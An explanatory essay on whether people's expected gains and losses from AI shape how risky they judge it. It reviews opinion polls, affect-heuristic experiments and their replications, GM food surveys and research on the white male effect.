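# How expected gains and losses shape who sees AI as risky

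## What does it mean to say that benefits shape perceived risk?

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, as that person reports it in a survey or an experiment. Psychologists began studying it in the 1970s, partly to explain why the public so often rejected expert assessments of technological hazards. They soon began studying perceived benefits too. People tend to judge activities and technologies that they consider high in risk to be low in benefit, and vice versa. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found this pattern, known as the inverse risk-benefit relationship, to be robust. In a related pattern, people who expect to gain from a technology tend to think it less dangerous than people who expect to lose by it or to get nothing.

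This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are writing rules for the technology while much of the public is uneasy about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of US adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% five years earlier. Only 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. If worry depends on what people expect to get out of AI, the 52% might reflect how dangerous the technology is or how many people expect to do badly out of it, and those two problems call for different laws.

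### What the polls measure

The 52% reflects the balance between people's excitement and concern, which is not strictly a measure of perceived risk. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, without using the word "danger," and offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Someone who finds AI both thrilling and frightening would therefore choose the same answer as someone who feels only a little of each.

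Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, had separate questions for the two feelings. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. The same people also answered more specific questions, and their answers moved around a lot:

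- 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.
- 64% expected more harm than good in education, but only 45% did in health care, where 43% expected more good.
- 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities.
- 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make that job obsolete.

Headlines about the same poll, taken in a single week, could accurately report that 80% of Americans are worried or that 30% of workers are.

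The answer options also affect the results. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten US adults thought AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That is well below Quinnipiac's 55%, probably in part because Quinnipiac asked only about daily life and in part because Gallup offers a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five, so for the United States in 2026 the wording affects how large that lead is but not which side has it.

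*What Does the Public Think About AI*, a 2025 review of the survey literature by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, reports two British surveys from May 2023 with opposite results. When YouGov asked about the impact of AI overall, 35% of people were pessimistic and 19% optimistic. When the Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, 41% chose the positive half of the scale and 27% the negative half.

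Questions about catastrophe show another kind of gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a follow-up to the March poll, found that 73% of US adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll of 3,008 registered voters from a few months before, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of those voters put AI among their top two issues. The dates and samples differ, but most of the difference between 73% and 27% is plausibly because one poll asked about concern and the other about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can sensibly be very concerned, given what would be lost.

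In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson lists five technical uses of the word "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation value, which is roughly the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore give different answers to "how big is the risk?" if one means the probability and the other means the expected loss.

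Some questions go further and treat risk and benefit as opposites. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so nobody could rate it high on both. Such a scale may be fine for sorting optimists from pessimists, but it cannot be evidence that people who see more benefit see less risk, because it doesn't let them answer any other way.

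Little research shows how to translate answers to one general question about AI into answers to another. Dreksler and colleagues list the usual questions, which ask whether people support AI development, whether they approve of AI, and whether they think it will be good or bad for society, bring more benefits than risks, or make the future better or worse. They know of no study that has systematically compared the answers. They also drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies, in which 88% of the questions were about knowledge and beliefs, 7% about behaviour and 4% about emotions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and complain that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

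A societal judgement is about AI's effects on the country or people in general, rather than on oneself. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults about the next 20 years in *Americans and AI 2026*, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. The same people were less pessimistic about themselves, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Researchers asking whether personal gain lowers perceived risk therefore need to specify which judgement they mean.

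### The owner and the clerk

Suppose a small accounting firm buys an AI system to read and book its clients' invoices. The owner expects lower costs and more clients. Her clerk, who has booked the invoices by hand for years, expects shorter hours and perhaps no job. They have different personal stakes, meaning what each expects to gain or lose from AI in income, work, convenience, safety or status. If a pollster asks them both about the system and the owner is less worried, "benefits shape perceived risk" could describe the result in at least three ways, and people who use the phrase often don't distinguish between them.

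The owner may think the danger is smaller than the clerk does. For example, she might expect a serious leak of clients' financial records once every twenty years, while the clerk expects one every two years. They disagree about a fact, so at least one of them is wrong.

Or they may agree about the danger and differ over whether to put up with it. Both expect a leak every five years; she thinks the savings are worth that and he does not. This is a difference in risk acceptance, the willingness to put up with a risk of a given size. It involves no disagreement about leaks at all. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, give a simple formula for it, which Weber had used in earlier work on risky choices:

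RT(X) = PB(X) − b × PR(X)

Here RT is a person's readiness to take the risky option X, PB is its perceived benefit, PR is its perceived risk, and b is the person's risk attitude, meaning how heavily he or she weighs risk against benefit. Suppose the owner and the clerk both rate the risk at 4 on the same scale and weigh it equally, with b at 1. If she rates the benefit at 9 and he rates it at 2, her readiness is 5 and his is −2. She goes ahead and he would refuse, even though they perceive the same risk. PB and PR are separate inputs in the formula. The claim that the owner sees less danger because she stands to gain is stronger, because it means that PR itself falls when PB rises.

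Researchers can measure perceived risk separately from perceived benefit if they word their questions carefully. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 US residents online to judge 30 activities and technologies, repeating a study from 1978. Some participants rated only risk, and were told not to subtract any benefits, while others rated only benefit. Everyone then decided whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Fire fighting and smoking had the same average risk rating, 56, but fire fighting averaged 59 for benefit and smoking 13. A person could therefore think the two equally risky and want to restrict only one of them.

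The separation between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it is old and fairly uncontroversial. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on safety at work, illustrates it with a driver stuck behind a slow car, who first checks the road and then decides that the time saved justifies overtaking. Benefits plainly belong in the second step. Fischhoff (1994) argued in *Acceptable Risk* that deciding whether a technology's risk is acceptable requires considering both its benefits and the views of everyone who may bear the risk.

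The remaining possibility is that the owner really does face less danger. The clerk may be blamed if the system books a payment wrongly, and he may lose his job if it books everything correctly, which would save the owner money. Asked how dangerous the system is "to you", they could give very different answers and both be right. Researchers have long treated personal exposure as part of risk perception. *Demographic Influences on Risk Perceptions* (Savage, 1993) lists it as one of three factors that summarise attitudes to hazards, along with dread and whether the risk is known. For AI, the nearest available measure is occupational exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, but workers with a high score may either gain or lose.

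All of this can be true of the same two people at once, and the clerk could answer "more concerned than excited" with any mixture of these differences. A survey would have to ask about a specified harm to specified people to find out whether he sees a bigger danger. It would have to hold the size of the harm fixed to find out whether he is less willing to accept it. Finding out whether he faces more of it requires records of who gets hurt, which no opinion poll contains.

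The verb "shape" implies that the expected benefit comes first, but a single poll cannot show whether it does. The clerk might expect little good from the system because he already thinks it unreliable, in which case his view of the danger is shaping his view of the benefit.

### How a stake could get into a judgement

Suppose the stake does come first. It could change what people tell a pollster about risk by several routes:

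- A general feeling: the owner likes the system because it will make her money, and she bases her judgements of both its risk and its benefit on that liking, a habit that psychologists call the affect heuristic.
- Motivated reasoning: she wants the system to be safe, so she looks harder for reasons to think it safe than for reasons to doubt it.
- A net verdict: the pollster asks only about risk, and she subtracts the benefits before she answers.
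- Real differences in exposure: the clerk reports more danger because more of the harm would fall on him.
- A sense of unfairness: the clerk resents carrying a risk for someone else's profit, and he expresses this by rating the risk higher.

Motivated reasoning is the clearest case of error. The owner's profits have no bearing on how often the system leaks records, so if her belief about leaks follows her profits, it will be right only by luck. The clerk can make the same error if he wants the system to be dangerous because that would be a reason to scrap it. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show who is wrong, and the person with less to gain isn't necessarily neutral. A general feeling about the system leads to error in much the same way when it comes from the money. It is more defensible when it comes from experience, as when the clerk dislikes the system because he has watched it fail.

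The owner who answers "low risk" because she thinks "on balance, fine" is giving a net verdict. Her beliefs about leaks may be perfectly accurate, and the mistake is to read her answer as an estimate of harm. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, suspected that this happens a lot. They reanalysed ratings by 175 people of the risk of dying from each of 84 products, technologies and activities across US society. Although the question gave them no obvious reason to consider benefits, people still gave lower risk ratings to items that brought more pleasure or economic gain, with expected deaths and other features of the hazard held constant. The effects were modest, with standardised coefficients of −0.19 for pleasure and −0.14 for economic gain, against 0.37 for expected deaths. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that risk ratings are "net" ratings of whether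 a thing leaves people better or worse off.

Their evidence fits that reading but does not quite establish it, because a general liking for a technology would produce the same negative coefficients. They also used averages across respondents, so their result concerns which technologies get low ratings and does not show that the people who gain most from a technology rate its risk lowest.

When people's exposure to a risk really differs, they can report different levels of danger without anyone being mistaken. The clerk is right to report more danger to himself than the owner does. Either would be mistaken only if he took his own position as typical and reported the same level of danger for the whole country.

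Unfairness is the hardest to classify. Risk researchers have always taken it seriously. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that in later studies an unequal distribution of risks and benefits was one of the characteristics that made up "dread", the factor that also covers catastrophe and lack of control. Refusing a risk because it is unfair involves no error, since whether a person should have to bear a danger for someone else's gain is a question of justice, and the clerk is entitled to a view on it. If his resentment leads him to expect more leaks than there will be, he is wrong about the leaks. But if he expects the same number as the owner and calls the system "dangerous" only because the poll gives him no other way to object, his objection is sound, and the poll has wrongly recorded it as a judgment about danger.

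## Why do people who see more benefit in a technology see less risk?

The risk and benefit of an activity are separate facts, and learning about one tells a person little about the other. Knowing that roller blading is fun, for example, doesn't tell someone how likely they are to collide with a car. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that the two should, if anything, rise together across activities. Activities that do great good may be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to ban those that do little good and a lot of harm, so few of these remain. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and cigarettes are an exception. It also assumes that society has had time to ban such activities, which is less true of something as new as AI. Still, it gives no reason to expect the inverse relationship that people's ratings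 usually show.

People who see more benefit in a technology usually see less risk, but the pattern depends partly on how researchers ask. The 1978 study that Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated found little systematic relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of its 30 items, although later papers cite it as an early case of the inverse pattern. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's own ratings of 30 items, average risk and average benefit also show almost no relationship, with a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Vaccinations fit the inverse pattern, with 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, but nuclear power got 58 for benefit and 64 for risk, and police work got 61 and 54.

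By contrast, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), who updated the same study with 382 people and 24 activities in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found a "very strong inverse relationship" between risk and benefit in individuals' ratings. They had everyone rate both risk and benefit, which Fox-Glassman and Weber did not. Fox-Glassman and Weber also defined risk narrowly, as the risk of dying, and used a different list of activities. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most, but the contrast rules out the idea that people see risk and benefit as opposites however the question is put.

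### Across technologies and across people

A correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can describe how technologies differ or how people differ. Suppose the owner and the clerk from the accounting firm both rate vaccines 9 for benefit and 2 for risk on a ten-point scale, and cigarettes 1 for benefit and 9 for risk. Across the two technologies, risk and benefit have a perfect inverse correlation. But the owner and the clerk gave identical ratings, so that correlation cannot explain any difference between them.

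When asked only about the invoice system, she rates its benefit 8 and its risk 3, and he rates its benefit 3 and its risk 7. This kind of inverse relationship, across people, could help explain why some people worry about AI more than others do. A strong correlation across technologies is not evidence for it, because everyone could agree that vaccines are more beneficial and safer than cigarettes while their views on any single technology showed no such pattern.

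### The first experiments

Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Finucane and colleagues built the affect heuristic on this result. They argued that people's mental images of a technology such as nuclear power carry good and bad feelings, and that people consult those feelings to judge its risks and benefits because doing so is much quicker than weighing the evidence.

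The 1994 data also fit the rival explanation that people reason their way to an overall judgment of a technology and report it whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Finucane and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by putting people under time pressure. Reasoning takes time, so hurried people should do less of it and rely more on feeling. If feeling produces the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, time pressure should strengthen it.

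Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. About half the students had an on-screen clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, when the computer started to beep. The others could take as long as they liked. The results include both kinds of correlation, and also correlations within each person, which show whether each student gave lower risk ratings to the items he or she rated as more beneficial.

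| Correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across 23 items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within each person, across 21 items (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one item at a time (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlations between perceived risk and perceived benefit are large across technologies, with or without time pressure, but much smaller across people. Without time pressure, the correlation across people is only −0.12, which means that differences in perceived benefit account for a little over 1% of the differences in perceived risk. Under time pressure, it is −0.37, and they account for about 14%. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. Thirteen items had a statistically significant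 inverse correlation under time pressure, but only two, cars and mobile phones, did when students could take their time.

The groups had only 28 and 26 students, and a correlation from so few people can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The difference between the two groups' within-person correlations only just approached statistical significance. Even without a clock, students took only about 5.5 seconds over each risk rating, compared with about 4.4 for the hurried students. Since the gap was only about a second, the beeping clock may have done as much by flustering people as by cutting short their reasoning, though Finucane and colleagues expected time pressure to work in both ways.

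The result counts against the idea that people slowly and deliberately work out the difference between benefits and risks, because time pressure should have made that rarer. It counts less against the idea that people quickly judge a technology good or bad and then report that judgment twice, once when rating benefit and once when rating risk. Such a judgment would be hard to distinguish from a feeling anyway.

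Without time pressure, the correlations between perceived risk and benefit were weaker than in earlier work. Finucane and colleagues suggest that participants in the earlier work were hurrying through a long questionnaire. Most people who answer a survey about AI are probably doing the same, so their answers may show a tighter link between risk and benefit than they would show after thinking it over.

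The second experiment came closer to establishing cause. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risk and benefit to US society of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about each technology and rated both again. Depending on their group, the texts said only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and government inspectors at every plant. Its readers lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text did not mention any advantages of nuclear power.

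Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average shifts in the two ratings correlated at −0.75, but many individual students did not change their ratings. The text moved the rating it was aimed at in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the wrong way 23% of the time. The full predicted effect, in which the text changes one rating and the other moves in the opposite direction, therefore occurred in fewer than a quarter of all trials. The affect heuristic is a tendency, and this experiment gives no reason to think that most people's judgments of risk are simply the reverse of their judgments of benefit.

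### What a larger replication found

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and a far larger sample. They registered their plans in advance and analysed answers from 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The main result held up well, with a correlation across the 12 combinations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

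Each text was about either risk or benefit. The table shows, for each type of text, what happened to people's ratings of the other.

| Message of the text | Other attribute | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

In three of the four rows, the rating that the text did not address moved as the affect heuristic predicts. But people who read that a technology had little benefit rated its benefit considerably lower without seeing it as riskier. If anything, they saw slightly less risk. In the original experiment, the two combinations that went against the prediction were also low-benefit texts, one on nuclear power and one on food preservatives.

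This counts against the claim that people come to see AI as dangerous because they see nothing good coming from it. The experiments support a narrower claim, that people who learn of a benefit become somewhat less worried. That could still leave a gap between people who see a lot of good in a technology and those who see none, but the gap would exist because the first group feels reassured. The second group's worry would need some other source.

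One such source is an expected loss, which is different from a missing benefit. The clerk who thinks he will lose his job to the invoice system expects to be harmed. The low-benefit texts described no harm of that kind. The one on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or for running a refrigerator. So the replication cannot rule out that people who expect to lose from a technology see it as more dangerous. It does make it less likely that people see a technology as more dangerous merely because they expect to gain nothing from it.

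I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of these changes. They were measured minutes after participants read a paragraph about technologies that most of them had known of all their lives. A similar paragraph about AI might have a larger effect, because people's views on AI are less settled, or a smaller one, because they hear so much else about it.

### Feelings, subtraction or loose words

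The experiments by Finucane and colleagues and by Efendić and colleagues both show that information about a technology's risk or benefit can change judgments of the other. Efendić and colleagues say their experiment does not show why the ratings move together. Neither team measured how people felt about nuclear power or natural gas after reading the texts, so nobody knows whether feelings changed first and then changed the risk ratings.

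The low-benefit texts did not raise perceived risk, which is a problem for at least two explanations. One is that low benefit gives people a bad feeling, which raises perceived risk. The other is that the risk a person states is the harm she expects minus some fraction of the benefit. Under either explanation, lowering the benefit should have raised the stated risk.

Efendić and colleagues offer several possible explanations. News of a small benefit may be too dull to change people's feelings, unlike news of a danger. People may also pay more attention to risks than to benefits. Or they may have noticed that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, the real-world pattern that makes the inverse relationship puzzling. In that case, a low benefit would push the risk rating down while a bad feeling pushed it up, and the two effects could cancel out.

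Another possible explanation is that people simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, someone who lowers her risk rating after reading about the advantages of nuclear power hasn't changed her mind about accidents, but is using the risk scale to report a better opinion of nuclear power.

In the replication's one measure of emotion, American participants rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt at the time. The inverse relationship was stronger among those in a more pleasant mood, which might mean that cheerful people rely more on quick impressions. But few participants were in a bad mood, and the ratings measured their mood that day rather than their feelings about a technology such as natural gas.

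Better evidence for feelings comes from an older source. Gregory and Mendelsohn ran their analysis of perceived risk again on ratings of dread. The dread question asked whether people can think about a risk "reasonably calmly" or dread it as a gut reaction. If feelings connect benefit to risk, benefits ought to matter more for dread than for judgments of how likely people are to die. They did, by a factor of two:

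| Standardised coefficient | Dread | Perceived risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic gain | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Expected deaths | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Expected deaths were among the best predictors of perceived risk, but they had almost no bearing on dread. So more beneficial technologies tend to be less dreaded, regardless of expected deaths. This fits the affect heuristic better than careful subtraction of benefits from harms, because someone doing that subtraction would presumably start with the harms. However, this is only a pattern across technologies.

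Feelings probably explain part of why people who see more benefit in a technology see less risk. The time-pressure result and the dread ratings both support this, but neither rules out the other explanations.

### Seventy-one futures for AI

None of these experiments included AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in attitudes to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, education and other traits. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. Some statements were hopeful ("improves our health"), some grim ("destroys humanity") and some odd ("is humorous"). People rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

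Ratings run from −100% to +100%, with 0 as neutral. On average, people rated the statements as risky (+35%), slightly below neutral for usefulness (−5%) and somewhat negative overall (−20%). They rated medical diagnosis by AI as the most useful (+32%) and moderately risky (+21%). They rated misuse of AI by criminals as the riskiest (+68%) and gave it −27% for usefulness.

Statements about AI that were rated more useful tended to be rated less risky, and people who saw AI as more useful tended to see it as less risky. Across the 71 statements, average risk and average usefulness correlated at −0.52. Across the 1,100 people, using each person's average over 15 statements, the correlation was −0.64, so people's views of AI's usefulness account for about 41% of the differences in how risky they think it is. Age, gender, comfort with technology and self-reported readiness to use AI together explained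 only 6%.

The correlation across statements is the less surprising of the two. Nobody filtered out scenarios that are both harmful and useless, so the list contains plenty of them, such as AI deciding about our death and AI controlled by an elite. High risk and low benefit are the correct answers for many of these. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics could have produced a spurious relationship.

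That objection applies less to the correlation across people, since everyone drew from the same list. But −0.64 is far stronger than the −0.12 or even the −0.37 that Finucane and colleagues found, and some of the difference comes from the method. Finucane and colleagues correlated ratings of one item at a time, whereas Brauner and colleagues averaged 15 ratings for each person, which removes a lot of random noise and makes general attitudes to AI more visible. Half of Brauner and colleagues' participants also finished the survey in under ten minutes, including 75 ratings of AI statements and several personality scales, so they can't have spent more than a few seconds on most statements.

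The answer scales may also have contributed. The paper lists one as running from low-risk to high-risk and another from useful to useless. If participants saw them in that order, anyone who habitually clicked towards the right would have appeared to find AI both risky and useless, even without a considered view of either. Brauner and colleagues removed people who rushed or failed an attention check, which would exclude the most extreme cases but not people with only a mild habit of clicking right.

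They also worked out how people combine risk and benefit into an overall opinion. With all three measured on the same scale, the fitted equation is approximately

V = 1 − 0.49 × R + 0.67 × B

where V is the overall value that people gave a statement, R its perceived risk and B its perceived benefit, all in percentage points. (The full equation has a further term for the combination of risk and benefit, which was not statistically significant.) For medical diagnosis, with R at 21 and B at 32, it gives about 12, and the actual average was 16. Across all 71 statements the model explained 96.5% of the variation in overall value. How likely people thought a statement was to come true made no significant difference.

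Benefit therefore weighs about 1.4 times as much as risk. Brauner and colleagues conclude that showing people the benefits of AI is key to improving attitudes toward it. The equation supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to, though the conclusion may be right. "Useful" is close in meaning to "positive", and the two ratings correlated at 0.90 across statements, so part of the extra weight on benefit could come from the overlap in wording. The equation also describes which uses of AI people like, so a person who hears about a benefit may not change her opinion by the amount it predicts. If anything, the 96.5% fit suggests that people rated risk, benefit and overall value almost as a single judgment, roughly as the affect heuristic predicts.

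### Benefit to whom?

In nearly all of this research, "benefit" means benefit to society. Finucane and colleagues asked students about Australian society and US society as a whole. Efendić and colleagues kept that wording for their American participants and named no beneficiary for the British ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber told people to consider jobs, money, enjoyment and health for everyone, and noted that something that benefits few people has a smaller total benefit. None of these studies asked participants what they personally stood to gain.

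The German survey is less clear-cut. Brauner and colleagues describe their risk question as being about personal risk, but their benefit question asked only whether something was useful, without saying to whom. They also asked how harmful each statement was to society, but dropped that question because the answers correlated at 0.93 with those on personal risk. Respondents evidently did not distinguish much between danger to themselves and danger to everyone. Most of the statements gave them little reason to, since they concerned public matters such as warfare, justice and political decisions. The few personal statements stand out, with "threatens my professional future" getting a risk rating of only +15%, compared with +49% for "destroys many jobs".

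Gregory and Mendelsohn come closest to separating private from public gains, because their pleasure ratings covered benefits such as entertainment and relaxation, while their economic ratings covered jobs, income and productivity. Pleasure had the stronger link with low perceived risk, and that link was stronger for technologies than for other products and activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that people may undervalue the benefits of things they don't use themselves, and may be wary of things that corporations or other third parties control. Both ideas could apply to AI. But participants rated how much pleasure a technology gives, not how much they personally got from it, so the ratings don't directly measure personal benefit.

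People who see more benefit to society in a technology could see less risk in it even if their personal stakes had no influence on their judgment. A clerk may believe that AI will make the whole economy richer and also that it will eliminate his job. In most of these studies, he would count as someone who sees a large benefit.

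## Did gains and losses shape how people judged earlier technologies?

Genetically modified (GM) crops promised higher yields to farmers but little to shoppers. A wind turbine earns money for the landowner, but the neighbours also hear its noise. When a technology's gains and burdens fall on different people, researchers can check whether those who gain worry less. They have done this since the 1990s, but some asked people how big the risk was, some whether they supported the technology, and some how much it annoyed them. A benefit could raise support or reduce annoyance without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

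### GM food in Europe

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued that many Europeans objected to GM food in the 1990s simply because they couldn't see the point of it. Companies and regulators mostly blamed exaggerated fears. Scientific assessments had found no risks peculiar to GM crops and experts thought the benefits were obvious, so the remedy seemed to be better information about risk.

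In group discussions in ten European countries, people asked why anyone should change food that was already wholesome and plentiful in the shops. They had similar doubts about breeding pigs for transplant organs, since it might be easier to persuade more people to carry donor cards.

Gaskell and colleagues then used the Eurobarometer, a regular European survey, which in 1999 covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Respondents agreed or disagreed that "GM food will bring benefits to many people" and that "GM food poses no risk to future generations". They also said whether society should encourage GM food, a question about acceptance. Gaskell and colleagues excluded everyone who was neutral or unsure about the risk or the benefit, and sorted the remaining 4,524 people into four groups.

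| Group | Sees a benefit? | Sees a risk? | Share of people | Support GM food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |

Seeing a benefit made more difference to support for GM food than seeing a risk. Seeing a risk went with a drop in support from 81% to 52% among people who saw a benefit, but only from 27% to 17% among people who saw none. Gaskell and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the full answer scales, and it did not change when they controlled for trust, scientific knowledge, optimism about technology, gender and education.

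They suggest that many sceptics follow a "lexicographic" rule, deciding on the most important attribute alone if that is enough to decide. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only if the first letter doesn't settle it. For GM food, the most important attribute would be benefit. A person who sees no benefit says no without considering the risk, while a person who sees some benefit weighs it against the risk. This differs from Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula for readiness to take a risk, in which a given amount of perceived risk always counts equally, whatever the benefit.

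The evidence for the rule itself is weak. Gaskell and colleagues thought of it after seeing the data, and they concede that the groups may instead give different weights to risk and benefit. If the sceptics followed the rule strictly, seeing a risk would make no difference to people who see no benefit, yet their support was ten points lower when they saw one. Support among people who saw no benefit was also already so low that seeing a risk could not lower it much further.

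There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a lack of benefit is enough to put most people off. Only 27% of the uninterested group, who saw neither benefit nor risk in GM food, supported it. This group had only about 270 people, and Gaskell and colleagues dropped it from most of their analysis because they suspected that its members had no real opinion. The sceptics can't be used to test the claim, because they saw a risk as well as no benefit and could have objected for either reason.

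The survey also shows the inverse risk-benefit relationship. Of the people who saw a benefit, 56% saw a risk, compared with 91% of those who saw no benefit. Part of that gap may come from people who habitually disagree with survey statements, since they would reject both "benefits to many people" and "no risk". Gaskell and colleagues report that other pairs of questions gave essentially the same results, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

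So the European case is mainly about acceptance, and it shows that reassurance has limits. Sceptics who were persuaded that GM food was safe, but not that it was useful, would join the uninterested, among whom support was only 27%. By contrast, people bought mobile phones because they were useful, even though the press often reported fears that they might damage the brain. People could also choose whether to buy a phone, whereas they could not make that choice about GM food when it was unlabelled.

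Some opposition to AI may likewise come from people who have no use for it but don't think it especially dangerous. But like most research on the inverse relationship, the GM survey did not cover what respondents themselves stood to gain, so it can't show whether farmers or people at seed companies saw less danger than everyone else.

### The white male effect

Researchers can look for the influence of a person's own position by comparing social groups that have done well out of industry and technology with groups that have done less well. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,512 Americans by telephone in the winter of 1992–93. They measured perceived risk by asking people to rate the health risk of 25 hazards to the American public, from nuclear power to suntanning, on a four-point scale from "almost no health risk" to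 "high health risk".

On average, white men rated all 25 hazards as less risky than white women did. Researchers had explained similar gaps between men and women in earlier studies by biology or by women's role in caring for others. But nonwhite men and women gave nearly the same ratings, differing significantly only on stress. A biological difference between men and women should appear among nonwhite people too, so Flynn and colleagues looked for social explanations.

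They found that some white men were pulling the average down. They started with the white man who gave the lowest ratings and kept adding the next lowest, until the white men who were left had the same average as everyone else in the survey. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Compared with all the other respondents, the 246 were:

- better educated, with 43% holding a degree against 26%
- richer, with 32% having household incomes above $50,000 against 21%
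- more conservative, at 48% against 33%
- more willing to trust government and industry to manage technological risks, at 48% against 31%

They were also more likely to think it acceptable for society to impose a very small risk on people without their consent (32% against 21%). So the two groups differed in how much risk they accepted as well as how much they perceived.

The procedure would produce a low-rating subgroup in any group with a low average, so the 40% figure does not show that white men come in two distinct types. Another 124 people, most of them white women, scored in the same range as the 246. In a later survey that used the same procedure, 48% of white men were in the low-rating group.

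Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it", while other people have less power and benefit less from the same technologies. They said their survey could not fully test this. The survey does offer some evidence against the simpler explanation that people see less danger because they have more money. The differences by race and gender hardly shrank when they controlled for income, education, political views and several other traits.

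### Do people who feel vulnerable see more risk?

Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested the idea more directly. They analysed interviews with 1,192 Americans from 1997–98 and deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. People rated the risks that 19 hazards posed to the American public, and white men again gave the lowest ratings overall.

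Two sets of questions were new. The first measured vulnerability, with questions about whether people often felt discriminated against, felt that their world was falling apart, had little control over risks to their health, and thought that "people like me aren't benefiting from the growth of the economy". It also covered their health and medical care. The second measured belief in environmental injustice, such as the belief that minority communities are forced to accept more industrial pollution than others.

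If women and nonwhite people see more risk because they feel vulnerable and unfairly treated, then differences by race and gender should shrink when the analysis accounts for these feelings. In the table of results, each coefficient shows how strongly a trait predicts perceived risk when the others in its column are held constant, and 0 means no relationship.

| Standardised coefficient | Race and gender only | Vulnerability and injustice added |
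| --- | --- | --- |
| Being a woman | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Being white | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Feeling vulnerable | | 0.27 |
| Believing in environmental injustice | | 0.18 |

The explanation works fairly well for race, whose coefficient fell by more than half, but poorly for gender, whose coefficient barely changed. White men who scored high on both vulnerability and injustice rated risks much as other high scorers did, but there were only 34 of them, and Satterfield and colleagues call the result suggestive.

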